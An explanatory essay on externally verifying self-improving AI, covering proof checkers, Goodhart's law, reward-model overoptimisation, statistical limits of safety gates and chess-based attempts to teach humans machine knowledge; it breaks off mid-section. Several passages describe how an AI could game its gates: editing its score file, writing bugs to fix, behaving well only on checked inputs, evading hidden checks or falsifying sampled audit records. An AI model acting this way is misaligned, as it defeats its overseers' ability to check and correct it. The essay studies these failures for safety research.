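# External verification of self-improving AI and its limits

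## What would it mean to verify a self-improving AI from outside?

A self-improving AI is one that changes its own code, weights, tools or training, or that works on building its successor. External verification means checking those changes with procedures that the AI does not write, run or control. The subject draws on computer science, where programmers have long checked software with tests and mathematical proofs, and on AI safety, which studies how to keep powerful AI systems from doing harm.

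When a company tests a model and releases it unchanged, the test results describe the system people use. If the system has altered itself since the test, the results may no longer apply, and someone has to check it again. If it changes a hundred times a day, most of the checking has to be automatic. Asking the AI whether its latest change is safe would be quick, but its answer is only as reliable as the AI itself, whose reliability is in doubt.

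### Rules in code and rules in weights

Much of an AI's skill consists of heuristics, rules of thumb that usually give a good answer. Programmers can write heuristics as code, and IBM's 1990s chess computer, Deep Blue, contained many. In a letter that the physicist Max Tegmark (2014) published on the web forum LessWrong, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky writes that Deep Blue's builders assigned default values to queens and to control of the centre, but the machine could still give up a queen when that led to checkmate. An engineer who thought a value was too high could find it in the program and lower it.

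A neural network contains no such entry. It turns its input into a list of numbers and passes them through many layers of simple units. Each unit computes something like max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b), where the x's are its inputs, the w's are its weights and b is a constant. Large models have billions of weights, and nobody picks their values. Training starts with random values, runs the network on an example, measures the error, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. If guarding the queen tends to win games, enough examples will move the weights to values that make the network guard its queen. The habit is spread across many weights, each of which also contributes to other habits.

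The builders can print or change every weight in the network, but they understand it poorly. Unlike with Deep Blue, they cannot read the network's rule from the numbers, let alone its exceptions. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside networks, recover some of these rules, but only piece by piece.

### Three kinds of self-improvement

A language model by itself only continues text. Ordinary programs supply its instructions, tools and memory, and control when it runs again. An AI agent with permission to edit those programs can get better at a job without changing its model's weights. A reviewer gets a list of the changed lines, which is about the best evidence available in this field. But some of those lines may be English instructions to the model, such as an instruction to check its work twice, and nobody can tell from reading them how the model's behavior will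 change.

A reviewer has much less to work with when the AI retrains its weights. The AI chooses or writes the training data, sets the rewards, and runs the training on a copy of itself. The reviewer can read the data and the training code, but the result is a new file of billions of numbers, nearly all slightly different from the old ones. Comparing the two files doesn't show what the model learned.

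An AI can also do the research that produces a successor. Anthropic's essay *When AI builds itself* divides the work of building a leading model into engineering (writing code, setting up infrastructure, overseeing training) and research. An AI that takes over this work shapes a model that does not exist yet and may have a different design from its own. The extreme case is recursive self-improvement, which The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* defines as a system designing and developing its own successor with no human intervention. A reviewer then has to examine a long series of small decisions about data, methods and experiments, and the network they produce is unreadable.

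### How far this had gone by late 2026

No company has reported reaching that limiting case, but the work has moved a long way towards it. In September 2026 Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which proposes that AI companies regularly disclose how much of their research AI performs, how well they oversee their AI agents, and where their computing power goes. Anthropic also released its own figures. Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February, Raj reports in *AI is now building AI*. "Led" means that the AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. On more than 90% of the work, Claude at least did large chunks under close direction, and it did not work fully autonomously in any measured area. These figures are Anthropic's estimates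 of its own work, and the company acknowledges a risk in using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*.

Knowing how much of the work AI does is not enough to tell how much faster the work goes. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data to estimate the speedup, and published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives the main numbers. On Anthropic's index of benchmark scores, its models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR judged overall that progress on well-defined tasks had doubled in speed, though 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised it. It was confident that faster growth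 in computing power was not the cause, and attributed roughly 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI, again with wide uncertainty. In informal polls, staff had estimated that the newest model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR treated this as very weak evidence.

METR also warned that the index may exaggerate the improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to verify. The best evidence that AI speeds up AI research therefore comes from work that is easiest to check.

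METR's assessment was also an outside check, in this case on a company, and it partly worked. METR concluded that Anthropic's public risk report from August had understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. But Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so readers have to take much of the assessment on trust. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, conceded that the redactions make METR's work harder for others to check, but defended them because the details could help other developers go faster.

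### Ten tests and a proof

A verifier is any procedure that accepts or rejects a piece of work or a proposed change. A verifier is a gate when it decides whether an AI adopts a change to itself. Suppose an AI has rewritten its routine for sorting lists of numbers, and its owners want to check the new version before the AI uses it.

Verifiers first need a specification, an exact statement of the property to check. For a sorting routine, "the output is in ascending order" is inadequate, because a routine that always returns an empty list would satisfy it. A better specification is that, for every input list, the output is in ascending order and contains the same numbers as the input, each the same number of times.

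Now suppose the owners write ten lists with their correct answers and accept any routine that gets all ten right. The AI's routine might compare numbers as if they were words, a common bug that puts 10 before 9. If the ten lists contain only single-digit numbers, the routine still passes. A verifier is *sound* if everything it accepts really has the property, so this test suite is not sound. A verifier is *complete* if it accepts everything that has the property. The test suite is complete because any routine that sorts correctly will pass all ten tests. In symbols, if P is the set of routines that meet the specification and A is the set that the verifier accepts, soundness is A ⊆ P and completeness is P ⊆ A. Either property is easy to get alone, since a verifier that rejects everything is sound and one that accepts everything is complete.

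Adding more tests gives only limited assurance that a routine is correct. There are 100¹⁰, or 10²⁰, different lists of ten whole numbers between 0 and 99. If a routine fails on 1% of them, it will pass ten randomly chosen tests with probability 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%. Bringing that below 5% takes 299 tests. This arithmetic assumes that the routine's faults are independent of the choice of tests. Once a process keeps whatever passes a known set of tests, the remaining faults are concentrated in inputs those tests do not cover. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking its goal once people or programs optimise for it.

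A proof covers all the lists at once. For example, one routine builds its output by inserting each number after the smaller ones and before the larger ones. An empty list is in order, and each insertion keeps the list in order without losing a number, so the routine sorts every list, however long. A proof checker, a program that confirms that each step of a formal proof follows by the rules of logic, can accept this argument without anyone running the routine. The routine that puts 10 before 9 has no such proof, because it doesn't sort every list. Barring faults in the checker itself, any routine it accepts is correct, so the method is sound. It is not complete, because the checker also rejects correct routines submitted without a proof.

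Proofs are attractive for checking an untrusted AI because they require so little trust. *The Surprising Security Benefits of End-to-End Formal Proofs* (2018), an essay from the Computing Research Association, points out that one proof-checking tool with a relatively small core can support all of a system's security arguments. It does not matter who wrote the proof, or why. The essay adds that a proof of the wrong theorem is not worth much, which is the same problem as in the empty list example.

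Proofs have also taken a lot of work. In *Prediction*, the computer scientist Martin Kleppmann (2025) gives the example of seL4, the core of an operating system. As of 2009, it had 8,700 lines of code, and proving them correct had taken 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. Kleppmann expects AI to make formal verification mainstream.

### Two hopes

People who want to check a self-improving AI without trusting it have two broad hopes. One is that the AI can *export* what it has learned, restating it outside its own weights as a lesson, a program or a proof. The chess network's tendency to guard its queen would become a written rule with its exceptions, which people could debate, test, or run in place of the network. But the written rule may differ from the one the weights follow, or may leave out the part that made the network strong.

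The other hope is to verify the AI without understanding it. Its weights stay unreadable, but it may make only the changes and take only the actions that a non-AI verifier can check. Such a verifier has no learned parts. It might be a proof checker, a fixed test suite, or a static analyser, which examines code without running it. Learned parts are excluded because a neural network verifier would have unreadable weights of its own, which somebody would also have to check. This approach works very well for the sorting routine, and nobody needs to know how the AI came up with it. It is much less clear how to handle an AI that has developed a better sense of which experiments are worth running, because no one has a specification for that skill, though it may be the most valuable thing a research AI could learn.

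### The brain at the end of the line

Tegmark's essay *Friendly Artificial Intelligence* (2014) questioned whether an AI would naturally keep its goals as its understanding of the world and itself grew. Yudkowsky replied in a letter, which Tegmark posted on LessWrong on 4 September 2014 as *Goal retention discussion with Eliezer*. He wrote that the claim about AIs keeping their goals concerned those able to predict precisely what their self-modifications would do. A younger system, perhaps "a big soup of self-modifying heuristics", could change a great deal before it reached that point. On either view, there is a period when people can't rely on the AI's own foresight to protect them, and commenters on the post debated whether outsiders could monitor it.

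One commenter worried that people could not tell an AI that was really learning from one that was playing dumb. Another, now listed only as "anonymous", answered that people could look inside the machine. A third objected that past a certain complexity, people would not understand what they saw. The anonymous commenter then made a more careful proposal. People would check that the AI's code had the properties they cared about by using tools that do not improve themselves, such as theorem provers, probabilistic code checkers and sandboxes (sealed environments for running a program safely), rather than by reading the code themselves. The AI would also have to supply full records of its computations, and auditors would inspect a sample it could not predict. The commenter compared the result to a lie detector.

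The objector still disagreed, arguing that whatever the tools, "you still have a human brain at the end of the line", and that brain can handle only so much complexity. The objector suggested testing whether someone with an IQ of 60 could use the lie detector to uncover what someone with an IQ of 150 wants to hide. A further reply was that every alternative strategy also has a human brain at the end of the line.

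The anonymous commenter is right that the limits of the human brain do not cap the complexity of what people can check, because a person who relies on a sound proof checker does not have to follow the proof. But those limits still restrict the specifications people can write. Someone has to turn "whatever properties the human cares about" into an exact statement and see that it is the right one, just as the person with the lie detector has to know what to ask.

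The plan for auditing records has held up less well because it assumed an AI that reasons in explicit probabilistic steps, each with a meaning an auditor could assess. A neural network can supply a full record of every multiplication it performed, but that record is as unreadable as the weights. Random sampling can also miss rare falsifications, by the same arithmetic as in the sorting tests. If auditors inspect 1% of the steps, they have about a 95% chance of catching an AI that falsifies 299 of them, but only a 1% chance of catching one that falsifies a single decisive step.

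Anthropic's figures for August 2026, as reported by Raj, give an idea of how much reaches a person in practice. Around 30,000 AI agents were working on the company's most-used internal platform at any given time. An automatic monitor examined every action before it took effect, and blocked about one in 47,000 of the more than one billion decisions that Anthropic analysed. The company's monitoring flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further review, and about 50 of those go to a person.

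## Why does a check lose value when an AI is selected for passing it?

Passing the ten sorting tests is decent evidence that a routine sorts correctly if its author never saw the tests, but much weaker evidence if a search picked the routine from ten thousand variants because it passed. A self-improving AI gets most of its changes through this kind of search, trying many and keeping the ones that pass.

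*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law. In its basic model, a regulator cannot observe the goal G, so it relies on a measurable proxy M and accepts anything for which M reaches a threshold c. A gate on an AI's changes to itself works the same way.

Suppose a gate scores a thousand proposed changes on 200 benchmark tasks and adopts the top scorer. The winner is probably good but also lucky, because skill and luck both raise the score. This is *regressional* Goodhart, and Manheim and Garrabrant hold that no inexact measure can avoid it.

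*Extremal* Goodhart comes from pushing a measure outside the range where it worked. An ordinary edit that makes a program faster while still passing the tests is usually an improvement, but the fastest version that passes may be one that stores the test answers and looks them up.

The *causal* form arises when someone changes the measure without changing whatever made it informative. Programs with many tests tend to have fewer bugs, partly because careful programmers write more tests. An AI that wins approval by raising the number of tests can add a thousand trivial ones without fixing any bugs. More crudely, it can edit the file that holds its score.

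None of these cases requires anyone to try to fool the gate. *Adversarial* Goodhart involves another agent with its own goals. An AI with a habit that its owners want to remove could work out which inputs the gate uses and behave well on those. It could also gain an advantage just by choosing which changes to propose. In one of Manheim and Garrabrant's models, the agent proposes changes for which its own gain and the gate's error have the same sign. The agent's average gain across all these proposals is zero, but positive errors raise scores, so the changes that pass tend to benefit the agent.

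Owners can also create the problem with an incentive. Manheim and Garrabrant retell a story, possibly untrue, that a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India led people to breed cobras. An AI that earns approval for each bug it fixes has a similar reason to write bugs that it can then fix.

### Why a score of 4 can mean a value of 2

In the regressional case, let G be the true value of a change, ξ the gate's error, and M = G + ξ the score. Assume that G and ξ are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and variance 1. About one change in 430 then scores 4 or more.

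Take a change that scores exactly 4. G and ξ have the same distribution and enter the sum in the same way, so their expected values given the score must be equal. Those expected values add up to 4, so each is 2. The expected true value is half the score. For other variances, the rule is

E[G | M = m] = m · Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(ξ)),

which Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, derive in a slightly more general form. If the error has three times the variance of the true value, a score of 4 means an expected value of 1.

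This is disappointing but harmless. A higher score still means a higher expected value, so the top scorer remains the best choice. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls regressional Goodhart the easiest form to beat, because Bayes' rule gives the correction. Owners who want an expected value of 3 should require a score of 6. To make this correction, they need to know the variance of the error, which they can estimate only by measuring the true value of some changes directly.

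### Heavy-tailed errors

Normally distributed errors are almost never very large, but errors with other distributions can be. If a gate scores each change by how much it speeds up a program, a change that happens to break the timer may score a thousand times higher than any real improvement. Statisticians call an error heavy-tailed if the probability that it exceeds x shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential function of x.

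*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves two results about E[G | M ≥ t], the expected true value of accepted changes, as the threshold t rises. Both assume that the error is independent of the true value. If the error has a sufficiently thin tail and true value has no upper limit, the expectation grows without bound. If the error is heavy-tailed, and its tail is sufficiently heavier than that of the true value, the expectation falls back to the average of all changes.

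For example, if G is still normal with variance 1 but the error exceeds x with probability 1/x³ for every x above 1, accepted changes have an expected true value of about 1.1 with a threshold of 4, 0.3 with a threshold of 10, and 0.03 with a threshold of 100. The error exceeds 10 once in a thousand changes, while the true value exceeds 10 about once in 10²³, so almost everything that scores above 10 is an ordinary change with a huge error. Among the top scores, a higher score goes with a lower true value, which *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) calls the strong Goodhart's law.

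A pass/fail gate has no score to inflate, but it has a similar weakness when tasks get harder. If one proposal in a thousand really solves a task and one in a million passes wrongly because of a gap in the tests, about 0.1% of accepted proposals are false. If a harder task is solved by only one proposal in a hundred million, and the same gap still lets through one in a million, about 99% of accepted proposals are false.

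### What happened to reward models

The best measurements of Goodhart's law in AI concern reward models, which are verifiers with learned parts. A company that wants to train a chatbot on human preferences can't ask a person to judge millions of answers, so it trains a second network, the reward model, to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. It then trains the chatbot to give answers that the reward model scores highly.

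Because human judgments are expensive, Gao and colleagues used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used most of these labels to train smaller proxy models. They then optimised against each proxy, either by reinforcement learning or by generating n answers and taking the one with the highest proxy score (best-of-n). The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

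They measured the amount of optimisation by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which says how far the distribution of answers has moved from the starting point. For best-of-n it is log n − (n−1)/n, which is about 5.9 for n = 1,000 and 10 for n = 60,000. Writing d for its square root, they found

gold score = d(α − βd) for best-of-n,
gold score = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning,

where α and β depend on the proxy. The first curve peaks at d = α/2β and is back at zero at twice that distance. They chose its form from data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so the harm set in later.

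Regressional Goodhart with normal error cannot produce this fall, because under it a higher score never predicts a worse answer. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart. For example, a proxy may have learned that longer answers are better, which was true of its training answers but is not true of very long ones.

Heavy-tailed error would be another explanation, and Kwa and colleagues looked for it. They scored 16,000 answers from one language model with an open reward model, and the scores were close to normally distributed. If the errors were both light-tailed and independent of true quality, then by their own theorem the fall should not happen. They conclude that the errors probably depend on quality, and give an example of the effect. Suppose a gate scores very good and very bad changes exactly, but its scores for mediocre changes have errors with a standard deviation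 of 2. Even though the errors average zero at every level of quality, the highest scores go almost entirely to mediocre changes, and the expected true value of the changes that pass goes to zero as the threshold rises. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) sets out to formalise the law without assuming independence.

Developers often add a penalty for moving too far from the original model, measured by KL divergence. Kwa and colleagues prove that this penalty gives no guarantee when the reward is heavy-tailed. A model can behave normally almost all the time and, very rarely, produce an answer with an enormous score. Its average reward can then be arbitrarily high while its KL divergence from the original stays close to zero.

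Later work has made the choice of verifier look harder too. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained language models to judge which of two stories is better. Some judges answered directly and others reasoned in writing first. The reasoning judges agreed more often with a gold judge on a fixed set of human-written stories. But when the judges were used to train story-writing models, the direct judges gave better writers in seven of eight matched settings, with peak ratings 126 points higher on average. (The ratings are Elo points, the scale used for chess players.)

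In one run, a writer trained by a tuned reasoning judge rose to 803 points and then fell to 501. At the same stage, a writer trained by the untuned version of that judge scored 542, even though the tuned judge had agreed with the gold labels 83% of the time and the untuned one 60%. Owners who choose a check by its accuracy on a fixed sample could easily choose the wrong one.

The ranking calls for caution because the gold judge is a direct-answer model and may favor other direct-answer models. When Raychev and colleagues had a different model compare 80 pairs of stories, the direct judges' writers won only 42. High gold ratings also did not mean variety. In one setting, 94% of the best-rated writer's stories had the same opening line.

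### Where the pressure goes when a verifier is sound

All of these verifiers make mistakes about the property they are supposed to check. A sound verifier never accepts a candidate that lacks the property, no matter what process produced it or how many attempts came before, so selecting an AI for passing the check can't produce false acceptances. If an AI submits ten billion attempted proofs of a false theorem, a sound verifier rejects all of them.

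Selection pressure moves to the gap between the specification and what people want. The specification for the sorting routine covered only its output, so a proof checker will accept a routine that meets it even if the routine takes a week to finish or sends a copy of every list to a stranger. Meeting the specification is still a proxy for doing what people want, so all four forms of Goodhart's law can return. A longer specification removes some bad candidates, but selection then favors whatever the extra clauses still allow.

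Gao and colleagues measured the mismatch between the proxy and the gold labels, but they point out that real training has a second mismatch, between the labels and what people intend, which their experiments leave out. Their example is a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. A sound verifier removes only the first mismatch. To stay sound, it also has to reject some good candidates, partly for logical reasons that no engineering can remove.

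Commenters on the web post *Detect Goodhart and shut down* disagreed about whether anyone can tell a bad solution of this sort from a clever one. One argued that there is no structural difference, and that people call an unexpected solution clever when they like the result and Goodharting when they don't. The post's author replied that the principled difference is whether the plan exploits a discrepancy between the specification and the actual goal. That seems right, but finding the discrepancy takes information about the goal that is not in the specification, and a proof checker has only the specification.

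### Small errors over a million rounds

Most properties people care about have no sound verifier yet, so gates will often be statistical. A low error rate may be good enough for one decision, but a self-improving AI requires many decisions, and the chance of at least one false acceptance grows with each.

Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, asks whether a gate can keep the total risk bounded while the total benefit grows forever. Let δₙ be the probability that the gate accepts an unsafe change at step n, and TPRₙ (the true positive rate) the probability that it accepts a safe one. The two conditions are

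Σ δₙ < ∞ and Σ TPRₙ = ∞.

The first forces the gate to become ever stricter. The trouble is that a stricter gate also turns away more safe changes. Scrivens assumes that safe and unsafe proposals overlap, so that any region containing safe ones contains unsafe ones too. Hölder's inequality, a standard result about integrals, then gives

TPRₙ ≤ C · δₙ^β, with β less than 1,

where C and β depend on how much the two groups differ. For two normal distributions one standard deviation apart, one valid choice is TPR ≤ 2.72 · δ^(2/3). If δₙ shrinks as 1/n², the bound on TPRₙ shrinks as 1/n^(4/3), and the sum over all future steps is less than 10. On average, the gate would accept fewer than ten safe changes, ever.

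The argument covers every schedule of the form 1/nᵖ with p above 1. It fails for some that shrink more slowly, such as 1/(n ln² n), where a statistical gate may meet both conditions. For those cases Scrivens has a second result about a fixed number of steps. With N steps, a total risk budget B, and normal distributions Δ standard deviations apart, the best possible gate accepts

N · Φ(Φ⁻¹(B/N) + Δ)

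safe changes, where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z.

If N = 1,000,000, B = 1 and Δ = 1, the optimal even split of the budget allows an error rate of one in a million at each step. Φ⁻¹(0.000001) is −4.75, and adding 1 gives −3.75. Φ(−3.75) is about 0.000087, so the gate accepts about 87 of a million safe changes. With only 10,000 steps, it would still accept about 33 safe changes.

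#### How firm is the comparison?

Scrivens contrasts the 87 with about 500,000 for a sound verifier, a figure that assumes the verifier can certify half of all proposals. In Scrivens's trials, the share was 0.352 on a language model and 0.286 on a small controller, which would give 352,000 and 286,000. Both are still thousands of times more than 87, so the exact share matters less than how the verifier achieves it.

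The verifier starts from weights θ₀ already shown to be safe with margin m. A Lipschitz constant L limits how much the behavior can change per unit of distance in the weights, so any new weights within r = m/L of θ₀ must also be safe. The verifier accepts exactly those weights. A builder can therefore raise the acceptance rate to 50%, or close to 100%, by making the proposed changes small enough. Scrivens counts each acceptance as a unit of utility, however little the change improves the AI.

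The AI also soon reaches the edge of the ball. Using bounds derived from the network's design, Scrivens calculates that 3.5 training steps fit inside it for a model of GPT-2's size, and 2.3 for one with seven billion weights. Somebody then has to verify a new centre, and would have to do so again and again to reach half a million acceptances.

The language-model trial used GPT-2, which has 124 million weights, with an add-on of 147,456 trainable weights. Scrivens trained it for 30 steps and counted a change as safe if the model's perplexity, which measures how badly it predicts text, stayed below twice the trained value of 16.3. All 50 random changes inside the ball were safe, and 8 of the 100 outside it were unsafe. Fifty successes are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 6%, so the claim of zero false acceptances depends on L. Scrivens estimated L from random probes and multiplied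 the estimate by five as a safety margin, and therefore calls the result conditional.

Even that overstates what the trial tested, because Scrivens capped the radius at 2.53, half the length of the starting weight vector. Dividing the margin by L gives a radius of about 97. Within the capped radius, perplexity rose by at most 0.05, which shows that small random changes do little harm by that one measure. A hidden backdoor might also barely affect perplexity, and it would then count as safe.

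The ceiling of 87 is just as sensitive to its assumptions. With Δ = 0.1 it drops to 1.6, and with Δ = 5 it rises to about 597,000, more than Scrivens's figure for the sound verifier. Scrivens reports Δ values between 0.059 and 0.091 for three physical control systems, which suggests a low ceiling, but those values depend on which features of a change the gate measures, and better features could separate the groups further.

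More fundamentally, the overlap assumption is false for the full weights if the ball verifier is sound and accepts anything. The verifier is itself a yes-or-no rule applied to the weights, so the region it accepts would then contain safe proposals and no unsafe ones. The assumption can hold only for a gate that works from a summary of the weights. The theorem therefore limits gates that discard the information needed to tell safe from unsafe, and it does not show that learning itself is the obstacle. Scrivens also lists exceptions, including discrete changes, and edits to program code are discrete.

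The theory overestimates statistical gates in one respect. Its main theorem assumes that the distributions of safe and unsafe proposals stay the same from step to step. But an AI selected for passing will produce unsafe changes that look more and more like safe ones, so a threshold that let through one in a million unsafe changes last month may let through many more today.

### Stopping early

Goodhart's law is often mild in practice. Gao and colleagues' gold scores rose before they fell, and a KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early. When Raychev and colleagues loosened the restraint on one of their writers, its peak gold rating rose from 357 to 1,122, with no sign that they had loosened it too far. *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks*, another web post, argues that regressional and extremal failures are over-optimisation mistakes that people should be able to avoid.

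How far is too far depends on the data behind the proxy. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove in a simple model that the gain over the starting policy is at most

σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where σ is the spread of true rewards, K the KL divergence allowed, M the number of comparisons used to train the proxy, and p the fraction of possible answers relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, further optimisation cannot raise this ceiling and may do harm. They trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons from a 70-billion-parameter gold model, and the best gain followed √log M closely. For best-of-n, the rule amounts to letting the number of candidates grow in proportion to the number of relevant comparisons.

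A self-improving AI can use up this allowance quickly, even if each round of selection is modest, because the allowance covers all rounds together. Picking the best of 10 candidates produces a KL divergence of 1.4. If successive rounds make independent choices, these divergences add up, and nine rounds come to 12.6, which is about the natural logarithm of 300,000.

Fresh judgments between rounds of optimisation help. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting the same amount of optimisation into k rounds, each with a newly trained reward model, adds βd · log k to the final gold score. Going from one round to two adds as much as going from 50 to 100. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes later work with a similar result, in which retraining slows over-optimisation but each round gains less than the one before.

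Stopping at the right time also requires knowing when the true value has peaked. The experimenters could see that from the gold score. In practice, an AI's owners see only the proxy, which keeps rising, unless they hold some checks back. *Detect Goodhart and shut down* proposes doing this for plans. The owners specify the goal in several redundant ways, let the AI optimise for some of them, and test the resulting plan on the rest. For example, they might tell an AI to have hot coffee on the desk in five minutes, without telling it they will also check that the number of people in the house stays the same and that the kettle boils the water. A plan that fails the hidden checks has probably exploited a loophole.

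The post describes two ways hidden checks can fail. If the owners revise the goal after every failure until a plan passes, they have in effect optimised for the hidden checks too. And if the AI knows that hidden checks exist, it will treat them as another obstacle to get past. The post proposes keeping that knowledge from the part of the AI that makes the plans, which is hard if the AI can read and rewrite its own code.

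## Can people be taught what a machine has discovered?

A gate can accept or reject an AI's changes even if the gate's owners learn nothing about what the AI has discovered. Export is meant to pass those discoveries on to people, and its most familiar form is teaching. Most of the evidence on whether people can learn from a machine comes from chess, where machines have long played better than people and researchers can measure what a student has learned.

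### A perfect player with no reasons

In 1977 Kenneth Thompson, a computer scientist at Bell Laboratories, presented a program that perfectly played one small part of chess, the endgame in which one player has a king and queen and the other a king and rook. The player with the queen can force a win from almost every starting position, and chess masters assumed they could do so. Thompson's program defended with the rook by looking up each position in a table of about four million. *Human Window on the World* (Michie, 1985) explains that Thompson had the computer build the table backwards, working out which moves led to each position until every position had a best move.

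Two masters, Hans Berliner and Lawrence Day, repeatedly tried and failed to beat the program. They wanted to know the main ideas behind its defence, but the table contained only positions and moves, and Thompson could not explain those ideas either. ChessBase's *How God plays chess* reports that other strong players would call the win "quite easy" and then fail to achieve it.

One of them was Walter Browne, a grandmaster and US champion. Chess players can normally claim a draw after 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, and Browne gave up after 45, still 17 moves from checkmate. The online article *Computer chess* reports that he studied the ending for a week before a rematch from a different position, in which the queen can win in 30 moves. He captured the rook on move 50, just in time to avoid a draw. So a strong player could improve without any explanation from the machine, although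 he remained far from perfect.

### The human window

Donald Michie, a British pioneer of AI, thought machine learning should aim for programs that users can understand, in addition to usual aims such as accuracy and speed (*Experiments on the Mechanization of Game-learning*, Michie, 1982). He called the range of programs that people can both understand and carry out the "human window".

In *From Chinese Room to Human Window*, van Emden and Vellino explain the idea by comparing four ways to program the queen-and-rook ending. One program contains only the rules of chess and searches through all the moves and replies. It is short and easy for a person to check, but nobody can follow its search in their head. Thompson's table is at the other extreme. Anyone could look up a move in it, as in a telephone directory, but it gives no clue why the move is good.

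The other two programs fall between these extremes. One has rules that group positions calling for the same move. The other divides the ending into stages, each with a goal such as driving the enemy king to the edge of the board, and needs only a short search within each stage. A person can both understand these programs and play by them. All four can play equally well, so one can't tell from perfect play whether a program is inside the window.

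Michie's concern went beyond chess. Van Emden and Vellino retell his example of the Dutch steel company Hoogovens, which in the 1970s put a rolling mill under computer control and kept its operators as supervisors. The operators could not understand what the computer was doing and were tempted to intervene when it was working well. Once they had learned to leave it alone, they failed to intervene when they should have. People who can overrule a machine therefore still need some idea of what its actions are meant to achieve.

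### Roycroft and the two bishops

Some tasks may have no human window. To look for such a task, Michie's group turned to a harder ending, king and two bishops against king and knight, for which Thompson had supplied a complete database. Michie and Hayes-Michie (1988) describe the test in *Semi-Automatic Methods of Knowledge Enhancement*. A. J. Roycroft, whom they call the world's foremost endgame scholar, studied the ending, and they later tested how well he played it. He achieved only partial mastery.

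Roycroft was about as well prepared as a student could be, but he still did not become a perfect player, even with a source of answers that was always correct. One scholar's result cannot establish a limit for everyone, and more time or a better teacher might have helped.

The group then chose an ending they expected to be even harder, two bishops against a queen, which has about a hundred million positions. They sent 13 grandmasters one of the longest winning lines in the database and asked them to divide it into phases of play. Only three replied, and all three asked the researchers to keep their comments private.

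Michie and Hayes-Michie wanted to build programs that could tutor experts in such endings, but they did not expect written rules alone to be enough. They argue that experts are usually wrong to think they can state the rules they use, and that the more complex a skill is, the more of it is intuitive. A master teaches an apprentice mostly through a well-chosen series of examples.

Michie also proposed three standards for machine learning. A program meets the weak standard if it improves with more data, and the strong standard if it can also express what it has learned in explicit form. It meets the "ultra-strong" standard if teaching this to a person measurably improves their performance. The third standard is useful because a fluent explanation may leave the student no better at the task. Testing the student before and after the lesson shows whether it worked.

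### Finding a concept inside AlphaZero

The most ambitious test of this kind used AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games. It combines a neural network that suggests moves and estimates who is winning with a search through possible continuations. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for ideas in AlphaZero that people did not have and tried to teach them to grandmasters.

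They define a concept as a unit of knowledge, and assume that the network represents each concept as a direction among its activations, the numbers its units produce for a given position. One late layer of AlphaZero has 16,384 of these numbers. If z is the list of these numbers and v is a list of the same length that represents the concept, then multiplying each number in v by the matching number in z and adding the results gives v · z, a score for how strongly the concept is present.

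To find v, Schut and colleagues compared the line of play that AlphaZero preferred with lines that its search had considered and rejected. If AlphaZero preferred a line because of some concept, that concept should score higher along it than along the alternatives. They therefore solved the problem

minimise |v₁| + |v₂| + … subject to v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t,

where z⁺ₜ comes from the preferred line and z⁻ₜ from a rejected one. When AlphaZero seems to be avoiding something, such as the loss of a piece, the inequality is reversed. Minimising the sum pushes most entries of v to zero, which keeps irrelevant information out of the concept. (As written, a list of zeros would meet every condition, so a working version also needs something to rule that out, such as a minimum gap between the scores.)

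This is a convex optimisation problem, so any solution that small adjustments cannot improve is the best one overall, and standard software can find it reliably. To narrow down the possible answers, Schut and colleagues added rejected lines that branched off at several later points.

The researchers first tested the method on concepts that people had already labelled, using single positions. At the layer they used most, the conditions held for 99% of new examples for concepts about which pieces were on the board, 92% for a set of strategic themes, and 76% for concepts taken from the chess program Stockfish. When they shifted the network's activations slightly in the direction of a strategic concept, AlphaZero got better at puzzles on that theme. This is evidence that the network uses the direction when it chooses moves.

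### Choosing what to teach

The method produces many vectors, including some for ideas people already know and some that apply to only one position. To find more advanced ideas, Schut and colleagues used only positions where two late versions of AlphaZero, 75 rating points apart, chose different moves. They then applied two filters.

The first filter was teachability. For each concept, the researchers collected positions that illustrated it and found an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in less than 20% of them. They trained this earlier version, the student, to imitate the final version on some of the positions and tested it on the rest. They also trained other students on random positions from AlphaZero's games to see how much of the improvement came from the concept itself. The students trained on positions that illustrated the concept improved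 much more. This filter removed 97.6% of the concepts.

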